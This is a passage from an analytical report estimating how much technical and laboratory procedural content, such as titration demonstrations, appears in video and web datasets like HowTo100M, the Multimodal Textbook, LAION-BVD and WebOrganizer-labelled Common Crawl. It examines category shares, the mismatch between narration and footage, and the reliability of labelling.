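
| Category | Tasks | Videos | Share of videos | Clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and Entertaining | 11,504 | 497,000 | 40.7% | 54.4 million |
| Home and Garden | 5,068 | 270,000 | 22.1% | 29.5 million |
| Hobbies and Crafts | 4,273 | 251,000 | 20.6% | 29.8 million |
| Cars & Other Vehicles | 810 | 68,000 | 5.6% | 7.8 million |
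| Pets and Animals | 552 | 31,000 | 2.5% | 3.5 million |
| Holidays and Traditions | 411 | 27,000 | 2.2% | 3.0 million |
| Personal Care and Style | 181 | 16,000 | 1.3% | 1.6 million |
| Sports and Fitness | 205 | 16,000 | 1.3% | 2.0 million |
| Health | 172 | 15,000 | 1.2% | 1.7 million |
| Education and Communications | 239 | 15,000 | 1.2% | 1.6 million |
| Arts and Entertainment | 138 | 10,000 | 0.8% | 1.2 million |
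| Computers and Electronics | 58 | 5,000 | 0.4% | 0.6 million |
| Total | 23,611 | 1.22 million | 100% | 136.6 million |

The three largest categories have 88% of the tasks and 83% of the videos, about 1.02 million. The other nine have the remaining 17%, roughly 203,000 videos. The number of technical videos in those nine must be well below that, since they also cover pets, holidays and personal care. Of the nine, only vehicles, education and computers have obviously technical names or include school subjects. Together these three have 88,000 videos, or 7.2% of the dataset, and more than three quarters of those are in the vehicles category.

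If technical work includes building and repair, it isn't limited to the 17%, because the other 83% includes home repairs (under Home and Garden) and woodworking (under Hobbies and Crafts).

### Where the technical tasks are

In their appendix, Miech and colleagues divide the 12 categories into 129 subcategories. No subcategory name refers to science, chemistry, laboratories or engineering. The closest is Subjects, under Education and Communications. It presumably covers school and university subjects, and has 89 tasks and 616,000 clips.

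The appendix counts clips instead of videos, but every category averages about 100 to 125 clips per video, so a subcategory's share of clips should be close to its share of videos. By that conversion, Subjects has roughly 5,700 videos.

The next table starts with Subjects and adds other kinds of technical work one at a time. Each row includes the rows above it.

| Definition of technical work | Subcategories added | Tasks | Clips | Share of clips |
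|---|---|---|---|---|
| School subjects | Subjects | 89 | 0.62 million | 0.45% |
| And electronics | All of Computers and Electronics, plus Amateur Radio and Optical Devices | 157 | 1.27 million | 0.93% |
| And vehicles | All of Cars & Other Vehicles | 967 | 9.07 million | 6.6% |
| And household building and repair | Home Repairs, Outdoor Building, Tools, Woodworking | 2,939 | 22.1 million | 16.2% |

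The broadest definition gives a share 36 times as large as the narrowest, compared with a tenfold difference from the choice of topics for OBELICS. The 0.45% here happens to be close to the 0.35% OBELICS figure for physical science, but the two are not independent estimates of the same thing. The OBELICS figure is probably a topic weight, whereas the HowTo100M figure mostly depends on how many articles wikiHow had in each subject.

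Each row of the table includes some material that isn't technical. The Subjects category could cover geometry, languages or history as well as science, although the verb rule should favour practical tasks. Computers and Electronics includes 12 tasks about software, which a video might show entirely as a screen recording. The vehicles category includes 34 tasks on driving techniques and 14 on vehicle sports. Nobody has published a breakdown of Subjects by school subject, so the laboratory share of its 89 tasks is unknown. Even if half were laboratory tasks, they would account for only about 0.2% of the dataset's clips.

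Some laboratory techniques also appear under the names of household tasks. Many pool owners use a test kit to measure the alkalinity of their water by simple titration, adding an indicator to a small sample and counting drops of acid until the colour changes. HowTo100M's Swimming Pools and Hot Tubs subcategory, with 38 tasks and 262,000 clips, may well include this test. Similar cases could occur in Gardening, where people test the acidity of soil, or in Crafts, where they weigh ingredients for soap. A count based on category names would miss all of these.

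### The household-repair boundary

Home Repairs has 1,391 tasks and 8.7 million clips, 14 times as many clips as Subjects. Whether this counts as engineering is partly a matter of judgment. A video on replacing a light switch meets the definition of procedural content, and the person in it may use the same kind of voltmeter as an electronics student. The dataset does include some hands-on electrical work. One sample search on the HowTo100M project page is "Check voltage", and Miech and colleagues show a group of clips they label electric maintenance.

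Household repair and laboratory work teach largely different skills. A person fixing a tap needs to identify the parts, remove them in the right order and stop the leak. A student doing a titration also has to measure volumes accurately, repeat the experiment and calculate a result. The Home Repairs label could also cover painting a wall or unblocking a sink, which few people would call engineering.

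Which total to use depends on the purpose. A total meant to show whether a model was trained on video of people using hand tools can reasonably include Home Repairs and Woodworking. The 16.2% would be very misleading as a measure of laboratory practice, because more than half of it comes from household work and another third from vehicles. Subjects, computers, radio and optics together supply less than 6% of those clips.

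### How many of the videos are instructional

A search for "how to build a desk" can return a review of a desk or a tour of someone's office, so Miech and colleagues labelled 100 random videos. They found that 71% were instructional, 12% were vlogs (personal video diaries), and 7% were product reviews or advertisements. They kept the non-instructional videos because speakers in them still tend to name the objects on screen.

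With a sample of 100, the true share of instructional videos could easily be anywhere from about 61% to 79%. At 71%, the dataset would have around 870,000 of them, which is still a very large amount of procedural material and a much larger proportion than in an ordinary web collection. But a video's task and category labels record only what the team searched for. If the 71% applied equally to every task, about 67 of the 95 videos for "Build a Desk" would be instructional, and some of those might be about building something else.

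Irrelevant videos probably become more common further down the search results. Miech and colleagues tested smaller versions of the dataset, selected by search rank on the assumption that higher-ranked videos are more relevant. The version limited to the first 80 results has 648,000 videos, so 47% of the full dataset comes from results 81 to 200. YouTube has plenty of videos about building desks, but a search for an unusual laboratory task could run out of relevant videos early and return lectures or equipment reviews instead. The 0.45% for Subjects may therefore include a higher proportion of irrelevant videos than the cooking figures.

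The 100-video check is too small to test this. On average, fewer than one video in such a sample would come from Subjects.

### Counting depicted procedures from narration

Speech transcripts are the obvious way to search for depicted procedures because they exist for every video, but they often don't match what is on screen. Miech and colleagues checked 400 clips by hand and found that 51% matched, counting any clip that showed at least one object or action mentioned in the speech. If a teacher says "now open the burette tap" while the camera shows a burette with its tap closed, the clip counts as a match because the burette is visible. The share of clips that show the action being described must therefore be below 51%, unless every matching clip showed the action.

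In a later, stricter check, Han, Xie and Zisserman (2022) examined 80 HowTo100M videos, totaling 10 hours, for *Temporal Alignment Networks for Long-term Video*. They marked whether the footage showed what each sentence of narration described, and if so, when. About 30% of the sentences described something visible in the video, and only 15% described something visible as they were spoken. At the reported average of 61 sentences per video, the check covered about 4,900 sentences (the paper's total of 49,000 looks like a slip).

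The 51% and 15% figures are compatible because they measure different things. Miech and colleagues looked for any named object or action in a short clip, while Han and colleagues asked whether the footage matched a whole sentence. All 80 videos in the stricter check came from the Food and Entertaining category. Cooks spend time describing flavours, which a camera cannot show. A chemistry teacher might spend as long explaining theory, or might name each step while doing it, so the figure for laboratory videos could be higher or lower than 15%.

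What speakers say doesn't always match what the footage shows. They greet their viewers, explain a step before or after doing it, and mention steps in a different order from the one they follow. *Video-Text Representation Learning via Differentiable Weak Temporal Alignment* (2022) gives an example in which the speaker tells viewers to select the correct program but doesn't demonstrate it, presumably because the instruction is clear enough. Speakers also carry out some steps without mentioning them.

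These errors can partly cancel out in a total, which makes them hard to notice. Suppose a titration video has 110 clips. The teacher describes a step in 40 of them, but the footage shows that step in only 20. In the other 20, the camera is on the teacher's face. Another 30 clips show a step while the teacher talks about something else. A search of the transcript would therefore find 40 clips, when 50 actually show a step. The total is off by only 10, even though half of the 40 clips are wrong and the search has missed 30 of the 50 right ones.

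Transcripts should work better for counting videos than for counting clips. If a video's narration mentions a burette, an indicator, an acid and a colour change, it is probably about titration, even if the words and pictures don't line up second by second. *End-to-End Learning of Visual Representations from Uncurated Instructional Videos* (2019) handles the same mismatch when training on HowTo100M by giving each clip several nearby captions as possible matches, instead of only the one spoken during it. A lecture with slides could still be miscounted, because it can use all the same words without showing any laboratory work.

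Single keywords are much less reliable. Miech and colleagues list "water", "oil" and "sugar" among the most frequent nouns in the narration, reflecting the large share of cooking videos. A search for "water" would therefore find far more cooking than chemistry. Their examples of badly matched clips include one whose caption mentions electronic devices over unrelated footage, which a search for electronics would have counted. Subtitle errors also make searches less reliable. When Han and colleagues prepared the cooking videos for training, they found wrong translations, repeated text and incomplete sentences.

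Software can find the right moment for some narrated steps. Han and colleagues trained a model that picked a correct moment for 49% of the sentences that had one, compared with 17% for CLIP. Models have improved much since 2022, but some distinctions are hard to see in any footage. The HowToStep data in *Multi-Sentence Grounding for Long-term Instructional Video* replaces the raw narration with short descriptions of steps. These mostly match the footage, but the program confused taking toast out of an oven with turning it over. Opening and closing a burette tap could be just as hard to tell apart, especially with a hand in the way.

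Later research on HowTo100M has also concentrated on cooking, so most of these methods have had little testing on technical tasks. For example, *Learning to Ground Instructional Articles in Videos through Narrations* (2023) uses 14,541 cooking tasks from wikiHow to train a model, then tests it partly on CrossTask, a smaller set of instructional videos. Of CrossTask's 18 main tasks, 14 involve cooking and 4 involve car repair or shelf assembly. An error rate measured on these tasks may not apply to laboratory footage, where the equipment is unfamiliar and often transparent.

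A direct audit would avoid most of these problems. An auditor could draw 200 videos at random from Subjects and another 200 from Home Repairs, watch them, and record whether each shows a laboratory or workshop procedure. The main obstacle may be obtaining the dataset. Miech and colleagues distributed links and captions instead of video files, and *Bridging Text and Video Generation* (2025) reports that these were no longer accessible as of 23 February 2024. The auditor would need a copy that another research group had saved, and would still be unable to watch any videos that their owners had since deleted. Researchers can find laboratory footage elsewhere. *LabInstruct* (2026), a test of generated videos of laboratory procedures, took its material from YouTube, the Chinese video site Bilibili and two specialist collections.

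## Later video collections: lessons, general web video and real laboratory footage

Cooking and home repair dominate HowTo100M largely because its search terms came from wikiHow. Later collections also take most of their videos from YouTube, but select them differently. The Multimodal Textbook gathers school lessons, and 6% of its videos are about chemistry, although its filters favour slides and animations over work at a bench. LAION-BVD collects videos on any subject and has about 65 times as many as HowTo100M, but its published categories are too broad to isolate laboratory work. Several research teams have also assembled real laboratory footage, in sets of 81 to about 1,000 videos sized mostly to each team's needs.

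### Lessons: the Multimodal Textbook

*2.5 Years in Class* (2025) describes how researchers at Zhejiang University and Alibaba built the Multimodal Textbook from teaching videos. They used GPT-4o to draw up a syllabus of 3,915 "knowledge points" in six subjects, such as the definition of irrational numbers. They then searched YouTube for each point and kept the top 50 results, which could have produced up to 195,750 videos. They removed duplicates and used a language model to reject videos with unsuitable titles and descriptions, which left 159,565.

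The team next transcribed each video and dropped those that were not in English, lasted less than 10 seconds or had very little narration. It then used two language models to assess each transcript for relevance, knowledge density and transcription quality, and removed a video if both models rejected it. This left 75,000 videos totalling 22,697 hours.

Finally, the team cut the videos into clips of 10 to 20 seconds, extracted 6.5 million still frames, and arranged these in order with the narration and any on-screen text. The result is a set of illustrated documents, much like pages from OBELICS, so a model trained on it gets no moving footage.

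The paper's appendix gives totals for each subject. The percentages and average lengths here are calculated from them.

| Subject | Knowledge points | Videos | Share of videos | Hours | Share of hours | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 725 | 21,700 | 28.9% | 4,423 | 19.5% | 12 min |
| Physics | 530 | 11,000 | 14.7% | 3,511 | 15.5% | 19 min |
| Chemistry | 410 | 4,500 | 6.0% | 2,643 | 11.6% | 35 min |
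| Earth science | 520 | 12,000 | 16.0% | 3,670 | 16.2% | 18 min |
| Engineering | 810 | 13,000 | 17.3% | 4,096 | 18.0% | 19 min |
| Computer science | 820 | 12,800 | 17.1% | 4,354 | 19.2% | 20 min |

Chemistry's share is almost twice as high in hours as in videos, because the average chemistry video is about twice as long as the others. Yet chemistry videos yielded an average of 52 clips each, almost the same as the 53 for the other subjects, when videos twice as long should yield about twice as many. The filters may have discarded more of the chemistry footage, or the figure for hours may be wrong. The table has at least one error elsewhere, since the knowledge points add up to 3,815 instead of 3,915. The 6% is probably safer.

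The appendix also lists text tokens by subject, but these counts don't help. Every subject has about 3,340 speech tokens and twice as many on-screen text tokens per video. Real lessons would vary more, so the team probably divided the overall totals in proportion to the number of videos.

As with HowTo100M, the shares depend heavily on the list of searches. Chemistry and engineering together make up 23% of the videos because GPT-4o gave them 32% of the knowledge points.

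Chemistry also yielded the fewest videos per search. Each chemistry point ended up with an average of 11 videos, compared with 20 for all subjects and 30 for mathematics. Chemistry searches may have returned more duplicates or fewer good lessons. There is also some reason to suspect that the filters rejected more of the chemistry videos.

### Lecture against demonstration

A chemistry video can teach titration with slides or by demonstrating it with a burette. Both kinds of video cover technical subject matter, and a slide that lists the quantities and steps is procedural content, but only the demonstration shows the procedure being carried out.

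The developers wanted scenes with "slides, blackboards, or demonstrative animations". Their software selects for these indirectly. One model writes a caption for each clip, another measures how similar the caption is to the narration, and the software drops clips with a low score.

Laboratory footage can pass this test if the teacher describes what is visible. But if the teacher explains neutralisation while turning the burette tap, the caption might be "a person adjusts a glass tube above a flask", which has little in common with the narration. A slide headed "Neutralisation" would match much better because the word is on the screen. The software keeps the narration when it drops a clip, so the dataset can include spoken instructions without the accompanying pictures.

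The step that extracts still frames may have a similar effect. It keeps a frame if its visual structure differs enough from that of the last frame kept. A new slide nearly always differs enough, but a flask that turns from colourless to pale pink might not, because the shapes in the picture stay the same. The extracted frames could therefore miss the colour change, which is the most important moment in the experiment.

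The earlier check on transcripts could also filter out demonstrations. It rejects narration that contains too little knowledge, such as the filler phrase "the next up is this", and people often talk roughly like this while doing experiments. In *ExpStar*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied narrated experiment videos and judged that over 46% of the steps called for a scientific explanation. Less than 5% of the original narration included one.

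These invented examples show what would probably happen to five videos about titration:

| Video | Procedural content | Depicted procedure | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slides on the theory of neutralisation | No | No | Kept |
| Slides listing the quantities and steps | Yes | No | Kept, including the text on the slides |
| Bench demonstration, with each action described | Yes | Yes | Mostly kept |
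| Bench demonstration, with theory as narration | Partly | Yes | Narration kept, some footage lost |
| Bench demonstration set to music | Partly | Yes | Removed |

A manual check of 100 samples, containing 1,421 images, found that 27% of the images were slides, 15% lecture scenes, 29% animations and 29% natural scenes. Real bench work would presumably fall under natural scenes, which also include photographs of landscapes and objects, so the share of images showing someone carrying out a laboratory step is probably well below 29%.

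None of the 100 samples was about chemistry. If chemistry makes up 5% or 6% of the collection, a random draw of 100 would miss it only about once in 200 to 500 attempts, so the team may have left chemistry out on purpose or not drawn the samples at random. The proportion of chemistry images that show real experiments is therefore unknown. The paper illustrates one chemistry lesson, which explains atoms, molecules and compounds with text and drawings.

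The Multimodal Textbook preserves sequences well. The team trained models on versions of three datasets with the images in random order. Performance fell substantially for the Multimodal Textbook and moderately for OBELICS, but hardly changed for MMC4. This fits how MMC4 was built, since its construction had already rearranged the images. The order of frames in the Multimodal Textbook therefore carries information, but much of it may be about how a geometry proof develops on a board rather than the steps of a laboratory procedure.

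### General web video: LAION-BVD

Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues (2026) built LAION-BVD by extracting video links from every Common Crawl snapshot available in March 2024, whereas HowTo100M and the Multimodal Textbook started from lists of searches. They found 4.7 billion candidates and kept the 1.3 billion that pointed to YouTube, Vimeo or Dailymotion. They tried to download 130 million of these and succeeded with about 60%, collecting 80 million videos totalling 13.5 million hours. YouTube supplied 97.1% of the videos.

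The collection includes only videos that a web page in Common Crawl links to, so it is still not a random sample of online video. For example, it would exclude a demonstration that a teacher shared only by email.

The three largest categories are People & Blogs (22%), Music (13%) and Entertainment (10%). LAION's announcement of the dataset also mentions news, education, sports and science, but gives no percentages for them. Since Entertainment ranks third, neither education nor science can exceed 10%, or about 8 million videos each. That limit is too high to be of much use, and even exact shares would not show how much laboratory footage the dataset contains, because a science video could be a documentary on black holes or a phone review.

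The category names match the ones YouTube offers uploaders, who probably chose them. A teacher could reasonably file the same titration under Education, Science & Technology or People & Blogs. In HowTo100M and the Multimodal Textbook, a category records which search found the video. Neither kind of label comes from anyone watching the footage, and a difference between the education shares of two datasets could be entirely due to who labelled the videos.

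The size of LAION-BVD matters more than its categories for judging how much laboratory footage it might hold. These shares are hypothetical:

| Share of videos showing laboratory work | Number of videos | Hours, at the average length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80,000 | 13,500 |
| 0.01% | 8,000 | 1,350 |
| 0.001% | 800 | 135 |

Even the lowest share in the table would give a developer several days of footage. At this scale, a very small percentage can still be a substantial amount of material, so calling laboratory videos "rare" is ambiguous without specifying whether the word refers to their share or their total amount.

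### What the captions of LAION-BVD could reveal

Hochlehnert and colleagues also released machine-written captions, which someone could search for laboratory work. They drew 2.4 million videos at random, divided them into 55 million clips averaging 11 seconds, and had a small vision-language model describe each clip in 20 words or fewer. If 0.01% of the videos showed laboratory work, the sample would contain about 240 such videos. That would be enough to estimate the share roughly, provided the captions identified them.

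The captions should be better than speech transcripts for this purpose because they describe the picture. Searching them would turn up silent demonstrations, and wouldn't turn up a lecture merely because the speaker mentioned a burette. It would also work for videos in any language, which is a major advantage because only 58.2% of the videos have a language label and about half of those are in English.

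Three features of the captioned sample could make a count too low:

- The team excluded videos longer than 30 minutes. These are about 7.5% of the full collection, but at an average of at least 30 minutes each they must account for at least a fifth of its hours. A recording of a whole practical lesson would be among them.
- The software discarded clips with almost no movement, which it judged from low-resolution images. A close-up of liquid dripping slowly into a flask might look static.
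- A caption of 20 words can mention a person pouring liquid in a laboratory, but it seldom has room for the quantities or the purpose. The captions could help count depicted procedures but would reveal little about procedural content.

The captions also contain errors. Hochlehnert and colleagues checked 134 clips by hand and rated 79% of the captions accurate, 19% slightly wrong and 2% seriously wrong. Most of the errors concerned the action, which was wrong in 17 captions (about 13%). For finding procedures, a mistaken action is worse than a mistaken colour, because the caption could describe filling a burette as emptying it.

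For a separate set of 300 million still frames, the team asked the captioning model for a "very coarse brief single line", and the captions rarely name specific objects. They mention the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which include beakers, about 21 million times, compared with 141 million times in an equally large set of ordinary alt-text from DataComp-1B, another collection of web images. If a search found fewer beakers in the frame captions than in alt-text, the cause could therefore be vague captions rather than a lack of beakers in the videos.

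Applying percentages from LAION's image datasets to video would be equally risky. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared 100,000 images from Re-LAION with 100,000 video frames, using a measure of how differently two sets of images are distributed in CLIP's representation. The distance was 33.92, compared with 0.16 between two random samples of Re-LAION, so video frames evidently differ from web images. Web images include many product photographs, whereas a video frame is more likely to show somebody halfway through an action. Procedures could therefore be more common in video frames than in web images, but the distance alone doesn't show which subjects differ.

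### Other general collections

Hochlehnert and colleagues list the main earlier collections, several of which overlap. HD-VILA-100M has 3.3 million YouTube videos with speech transcripts. Panda-70M, Koala-36M, VAST-27M and VidGen all take their clips from it and add new captions. If HD-VILA-100M contains unusually few laboratory videos, the other four probably do too. Finding similar percentages of laboratory videos in all five would add little confidence, because the measurements would mostly cover the same videos.

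WebVid10M contains 10.7 million stock footage clips with alt-text from the sites that sell them. Like the agency photographs in LAION, much of its laboratory footage is probably staged. A caption search might find a relatively high share of laboratory scenes, but few of them would show a complete or realistic procedure.

### Real laboratory footage

Several research teams have collected footage of people doing experiments, mostly to test what AI models can recognise or explain. The total lengths of ExpVid, ExpInstruct and LabInstruct are calculated from their published averages.

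| Set | Source | Videos | Total footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpVid | A scientific video journal | 390 | 53 hours |
| SciVideoBench | The same journal | 241 | Not calculated |
| ExpInstruct | YouTube and Bilibili | 1,011 | 72 hours of clips |
| FineBio | Staged recordings | 226 | 14.5 hours |
| LabInstruct | Bilibili, YouTube, FineBio and ExpVid | 81 | 29 minutes of clips |

It would be easy to conclude from this table that laboratory footage is scarce. But each set has a different reason for being small.

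Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) took the videos for *ExpVid* from the *Journal of Visualized Experiments* (JoVE), which publishes research methods as narrated films alongside written articles. They chose 30 videos in each of 13 disciplines, so the total of 390 doesn't indicate how many the journal had published. They also kept only videos in the middle half of the range of lengths, from about 6 to 12 minutes, and required a high transcript score.

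The labour required was a strong reason not to make ExpVid larger. It has 7,800 questions about its videos, and the simplest kind took an average of 0.3 hours each to prepare, so the whole set must have taken at least 2,340 hours. A benchmark ten times the size would be expensive to build even if suitable videos were plentiful.

The journal is much larger than ExpVid. A promotional brochure from JoVE advertises more than 1,000 new videos a year, and if that is right, the company adds more videos in five months than ExpVid contains. *SciVideoBench* (2025) describes another benchmark with 241 videos from the same journal, selected for features such as measurable variables and a logical sequence of actions. The two benchmarks may share some videos, so adding their totals could count the same experiment twice.

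*FineBio* (Yagi, Ohashi and colleagues, 2024) consists of 226 recordings made for the dataset and contains no web video. The recordings show 32 people carrying out mock versions of routine biology procedures, with water in place of the real reagents and the waiting times left out. The team filmed its own material because existing research datasets were too small or lacked detailed labels. One had only 16 biology videos, too few to train a model. Ego4D, a large collection of footage from head-mounted cameras, had 25 hours of laboratory work but only coarse descriptions of it. FineBio's size and the gaps in these earlier research datasets don't indicate how much laboratory footage is online.

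ExpInstruct, the dataset that Chen, Jia and colleagues built for *ExpStar*, is the best evidence here about public video platforms. The team collected videos with Creative Commons licences from YouTube and Bilibili, and ten students removed those that showed no experiment or only explained theory. This left 1,011 videos in 21 subjects across science, healthcare and engineering. Because the team took only Creative Commons videos, a collector who ignored licences would find more, possibly many more.

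The same project shows why transcript searches can miss laboratory footage. Speech recognition software sometimes transcribed "titration" as "tight ration", and the team used GPT-4o to correct such mistakes. A search for "titration" in the uncorrected transcripts would miss those videos unless the software had transcribed the word correctly elsewhere in them.

*LabInstruct* is the smallest set and has the strictest selection rules. Of its 81 source videos, 61 came from Bilibili, 15 from FineBio, 3 from ExpVid and only 2 from YouTube. *LabInstruct* required continuous shots from near the operator's point of view, with the hands and equipment clearly visible, and excluded videos with cuts, camera changes, heavy editing or a lot of on-screen text. Most polished educational videos would fail at least one of those rules. The low YouTube count is therefore a sign of how YouTubers edit, and it is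 consistent with ExpInstruct's much larger yield from YouTube and Bilibili.

### Why a small benchmark is weak evidence of rarity

The size of a curated set depends on at least three quantities:

videos kept = videos available × share examined × share that pass

If a team examines 1,000 laboratory videos and 81 pass, its benchmark has 81 videos whether those 1,000 were the entire online supply or 0.1% of a million. To estimate the supply, a reader would need to know how the team found its candidates, what share of all laboratory videos they represented, and how many passed. A fixed target, such as ExpVid's 390 videos, removes even this loose connection between benchmark size and supply.

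ExpInstruct shows that at least 1,011 openly licensed experiment videos existed on two platforms when the team collected them. This minimum tells us little about a collection such as LAION-BVD, where 1,011 videos would be only about 0.0013% of the total. The same videos may not be in LAION-BVD, because it excludes Bilibili and includes only some of the YouTube videos whose links were found. It would also miss any JoVE films available only on the journal's website. LAION-BVD could therefore contain many school demonstrations but few of the professionally filmed research procedures that make up ExpVid.

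## What finer audits of text-only web data show

Researchers have sorted text-only web collections more finely than the image and video datasets above, although much of the text comes from the same crawls. In one large sample, science and technology pages make up 4.1% of the text and tutorials 3.6%. If the two labels are independent, tutorials on science and technology make up about 0.15%. This is the closest available estimate of technical procedural content on the web, but it may not hold for illustrated pages.

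### Separate labels for topic and format

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) presents WebOrganizer, which labels each web page with one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. The teacher's titration page would probably have the topic Science & Technology and the format Tutorial. A history of titration would have the same topic but the format Knowledge Article, so a topic model can't reliably separate the two pages. A bread recipe would have the topic Food & Dining and the format Tutorial.

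The team labelled 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text, after removing duplicates and obvious junk. These labels matter most here:

| Label | Kind | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science & Technology | Topic | 4.1% | Natural sciences, mathematics, statistics, engineering |
| Hardware | Topic | 2.1% | Computers, phones, other consumer electronics |
| Industrial | Topic | 1.7% | Manufacturing, mining, farming, construction, chemicals |
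| Tutorial | Format | 3.6% | Recipes, DIY instructions, how-to pages, online courses |
| Academic Writing | Format | 2.7% | Research papers, abstracts, theses |
| Customer Support | Format | 0.8% | Troubleshooting guides and similar help pages |

The shares are probably of tokens rather than pages, since the paper's chart of the same categories uses tokens.

The definitions settle some cases that made earlier figures hard to interpret. The Tutorial label requires the page to contain instructions, so an advertisement for a worksheet shouldn't count. But a manufacturer's guide to its own pH meter would go under Customer Support, and a guide to repairing a lamp would probably go under Home & Hobbies, so a count of scientific tutorials would include neither.

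When Wettig and colleagues automatically sorted the same pages into 24 clusters by overall similarity, the clusters matched the topics fairly well (0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1) but hardly matched the formats (0.13). Using 576 clusters made little difference. The Nomic map of OBELICS also groups pages by similarity, so it may be much more useful for finding pages about chemistry than for finding instructions.

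### Making and checking the labels

The team drafted the categories from existing web directories, had a large language model (Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct) apply them to sample pages, and revised them after reading the results. Labelling the whole collection with the large model would have taken too much compute, so the team trained two small classifiers to imitate it, one for topics and one for formats. They trained each classifier first on a million pages labelled by a smaller language model, then on 80,000 labelled by the large one.

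On test pages, the small classifiers agreed with the large model on 93.5% of topics and 91.8% of formats. In the worst categories, agreement fell to 87.1% for topics and 80.5% for formats. These figures exclude pages where the large model was less than 75% confident, which account for 14% of the topic labels and 21% of the format labels. Agreement on the excluded pages is probably lower.

The test measures how closely one model imitates the other, so it would not detect a mistake that both make. Small error rates also matter more for rare categories. If the classifiers wrongly labeled 0.1% of all text as both Science & Technology and Tutorial, that error would equal two thirds of the 0.15% estimate.

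### Where science meets tutorials

Wettig and colleagues show how often each topic occurs with each format, but only as colours in a heat map, with no share printed for scientific tutorials. The simplest estimate multiplies the two published shares:

4.1% × 3.6% = 0.15%

This would be about 300 million of the 200 billion tokens. The estimate assumes that tutorials are as common among science pages as among other pages. Topic and format labels are nearly independent overall, with a dependence of about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this is an average over 576 combinations and is weak evidence about any one of them. Recipes and home repairs probably account for many of the tutorials, which would make scientific ones rarer than estimated, while online lessons in mathematics and science would make them more common.

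The heat map's colours represent a score called normalised pointwise mutual information, which is 0 when a topic and a format are independent and 1 when they always occur together. If s is the score and p and q are the two separate shares, the share of pages with both labels is

(p × q)^(1 ÷ (1 + s))

A score of 0.1 would raise the estimate from 0.15% to 0.27%, and a score of −0.1 would lower it to 0.07%. Most of the scores are close to zero, but even small scores can nearly double or halve the estimated share of a rare combination. The team released the labelled collection, so anyone could replace this estimate with an exact count of the labels.

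Even an exact count of scientific tutorials would not measure the amount of laboratory instruction. It would include an algebra lesson but omit the methods section of a chemistry paper, which would be labelled Academic Writing. A soldering guide on a hobbyist's site could be labelled Hardware or Personal Blog. The share of technical procedural content could therefore be higher or lower than the share of scientific tutorials.

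The estimate also changes when developers select pages for quality. Wettig and colleagues tested two common filters. FineWeb-Edu scores a page's educational value, and DCLM-fasttext identifies text resembling a reference set made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. The last column is again calculated on the assumption that the labels are independent.

| Collection | Science & Technology | Tutorial | Estimated overlap |
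|---|---|---|---|
| Before quality filtering | 4.1% | 3.6% | 0.15% |
| After DCLM-fasttext | 8.4% | 5.1% | 0.43% |
| After FineWeb-Edu | 15.8% | 6.7% | 1.06% |

The choice of filter can thus change the estimated overlap sevenfold, even though every page comes from the same collection.

The team searched for the mix of pages that would most improve a model's scores on two tests, one of academic knowledge and one of everyday common sense. The best mix had 25.5% science and technology and 20.3% tutorials, which implies about 5.2% scientific tutorials, or 1.6 billion of the 30 billion tokens selected for training. If the collection has only about 300 million tokens of scientific tutorials, it could not have supplied that many. When a category ran short, the team took every available page, so the model may have trained on nearly all the scientific tutorials in the collection, which would have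 made up about 1% of its training text.

### Library codes for 23.6 billion pages

The category Science & Technology is too broad to show how much of the web is about chemistry. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025), from the company Essential AI, applies finer labels to 23.6 billion English pages from 101 Common Crawl snapshots. Each page has a subject code from a free equivalent of the Dewey Decimal System, which libraries use to arrange books. The first digit gives a broad field, such as 5 for science, and later digits narrow it, so 51 is mathematics and 512 is algebra. Other labels record the type of page, the education level it requires and the kind of knowledge it contains.

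According to the paper, mathematics makes up about 0.5% of pages, and computer science and software 7.5%. It does not seem to give shares for chemistry or engineering, though its example use of the dataset is building a chemistry collection. Those shares should be easy to calculate from a trillion-token sample that Essential AI has also released, already divided by two-digit code.

The closest published total is for a science, technology and medicine subset that Hojel and colleagues selected for training. The subset has about a billion pages and 1.74 trillion tokens. Its pages are longer than average, so it makes up 4.2% of the pages but 7.3% of the tokens. It can't serve as an estimate for laboratory science because it includes medicine and computing.

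The selection rules also exclude much of the relevant material. The subset includes engineering tutorials, but for chemistry and the other natural sciences it includes only academic writing, knowledge articles and news, unless the page is also classified as medical, engineering or programming. A titration worksheet labelled as a chemistry tutorial would be left out, while an article on the history of titration could be included.

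As with WebOrganizer, a large model labelled a sample (104.6 million pages) and a small one learned to imitate it. The check was different, though. Hojel and colleagues compared the small model's labels with those of two other large models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a version of Cohen's kappa. This measure corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

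A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. The results for the most relevant labels were:

| Label | Example | 2,017 random pages | 871 pages chosen to include more science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject, one digit | Science | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Subject, two digits | Mathematics | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Subject, three digits | Algebra | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Page type | Tutorial | 0.88 | 0.86 |
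| Kind of knowledge | Procedural | 0.63 | 0.65 |

A count of chemistry pages would therefore be more reliable than a count of pages on analytical chemistry, the branch that includes titration. The scoring was somewhat lenient, because each model could give a page up to two labels and one shared label counted as agreement.

The "procedural" label is defined as the use of methods in a discipline, and the researchers left the labelling model to interpret the term. It might therefore apply to an essay comparing two methods of analysis as well as to a worksheet. For an audit of instructions, combining it with the more reliable Tutorial label would probably work better than using either alone.

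Human labels did not provide a clear standard either. Six people labelled 1,150 pages between them, and the average kappa between pairs of people ranged from 0.38 to 0.54. Each person agreed more with the language models than with the other people, and the two models tested agreed with each other at 0.81. The models may have labelled the pages more carefully, but they may also share tendencies that people don't. Either way, an auditor who hired people to label pages would need clear definitions and several readers per page.

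A single label for a whole page can also miss a short titration method that follows a long explanation of the theory. *The FineWeb Concept Atlas* (Monson, 2026) describes a dataset that divides 14.9 million pages into 95 million passages of about 107 tokens each and labels each passage's content and purpose, so the method could have its own label. However, the pages come from FineWeb-Edu, where science is almost four times as common as in the unfiltered collection, so the share of passages with a given label would not represent the web as a whole.

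### Why a flagged share differs from a subject share

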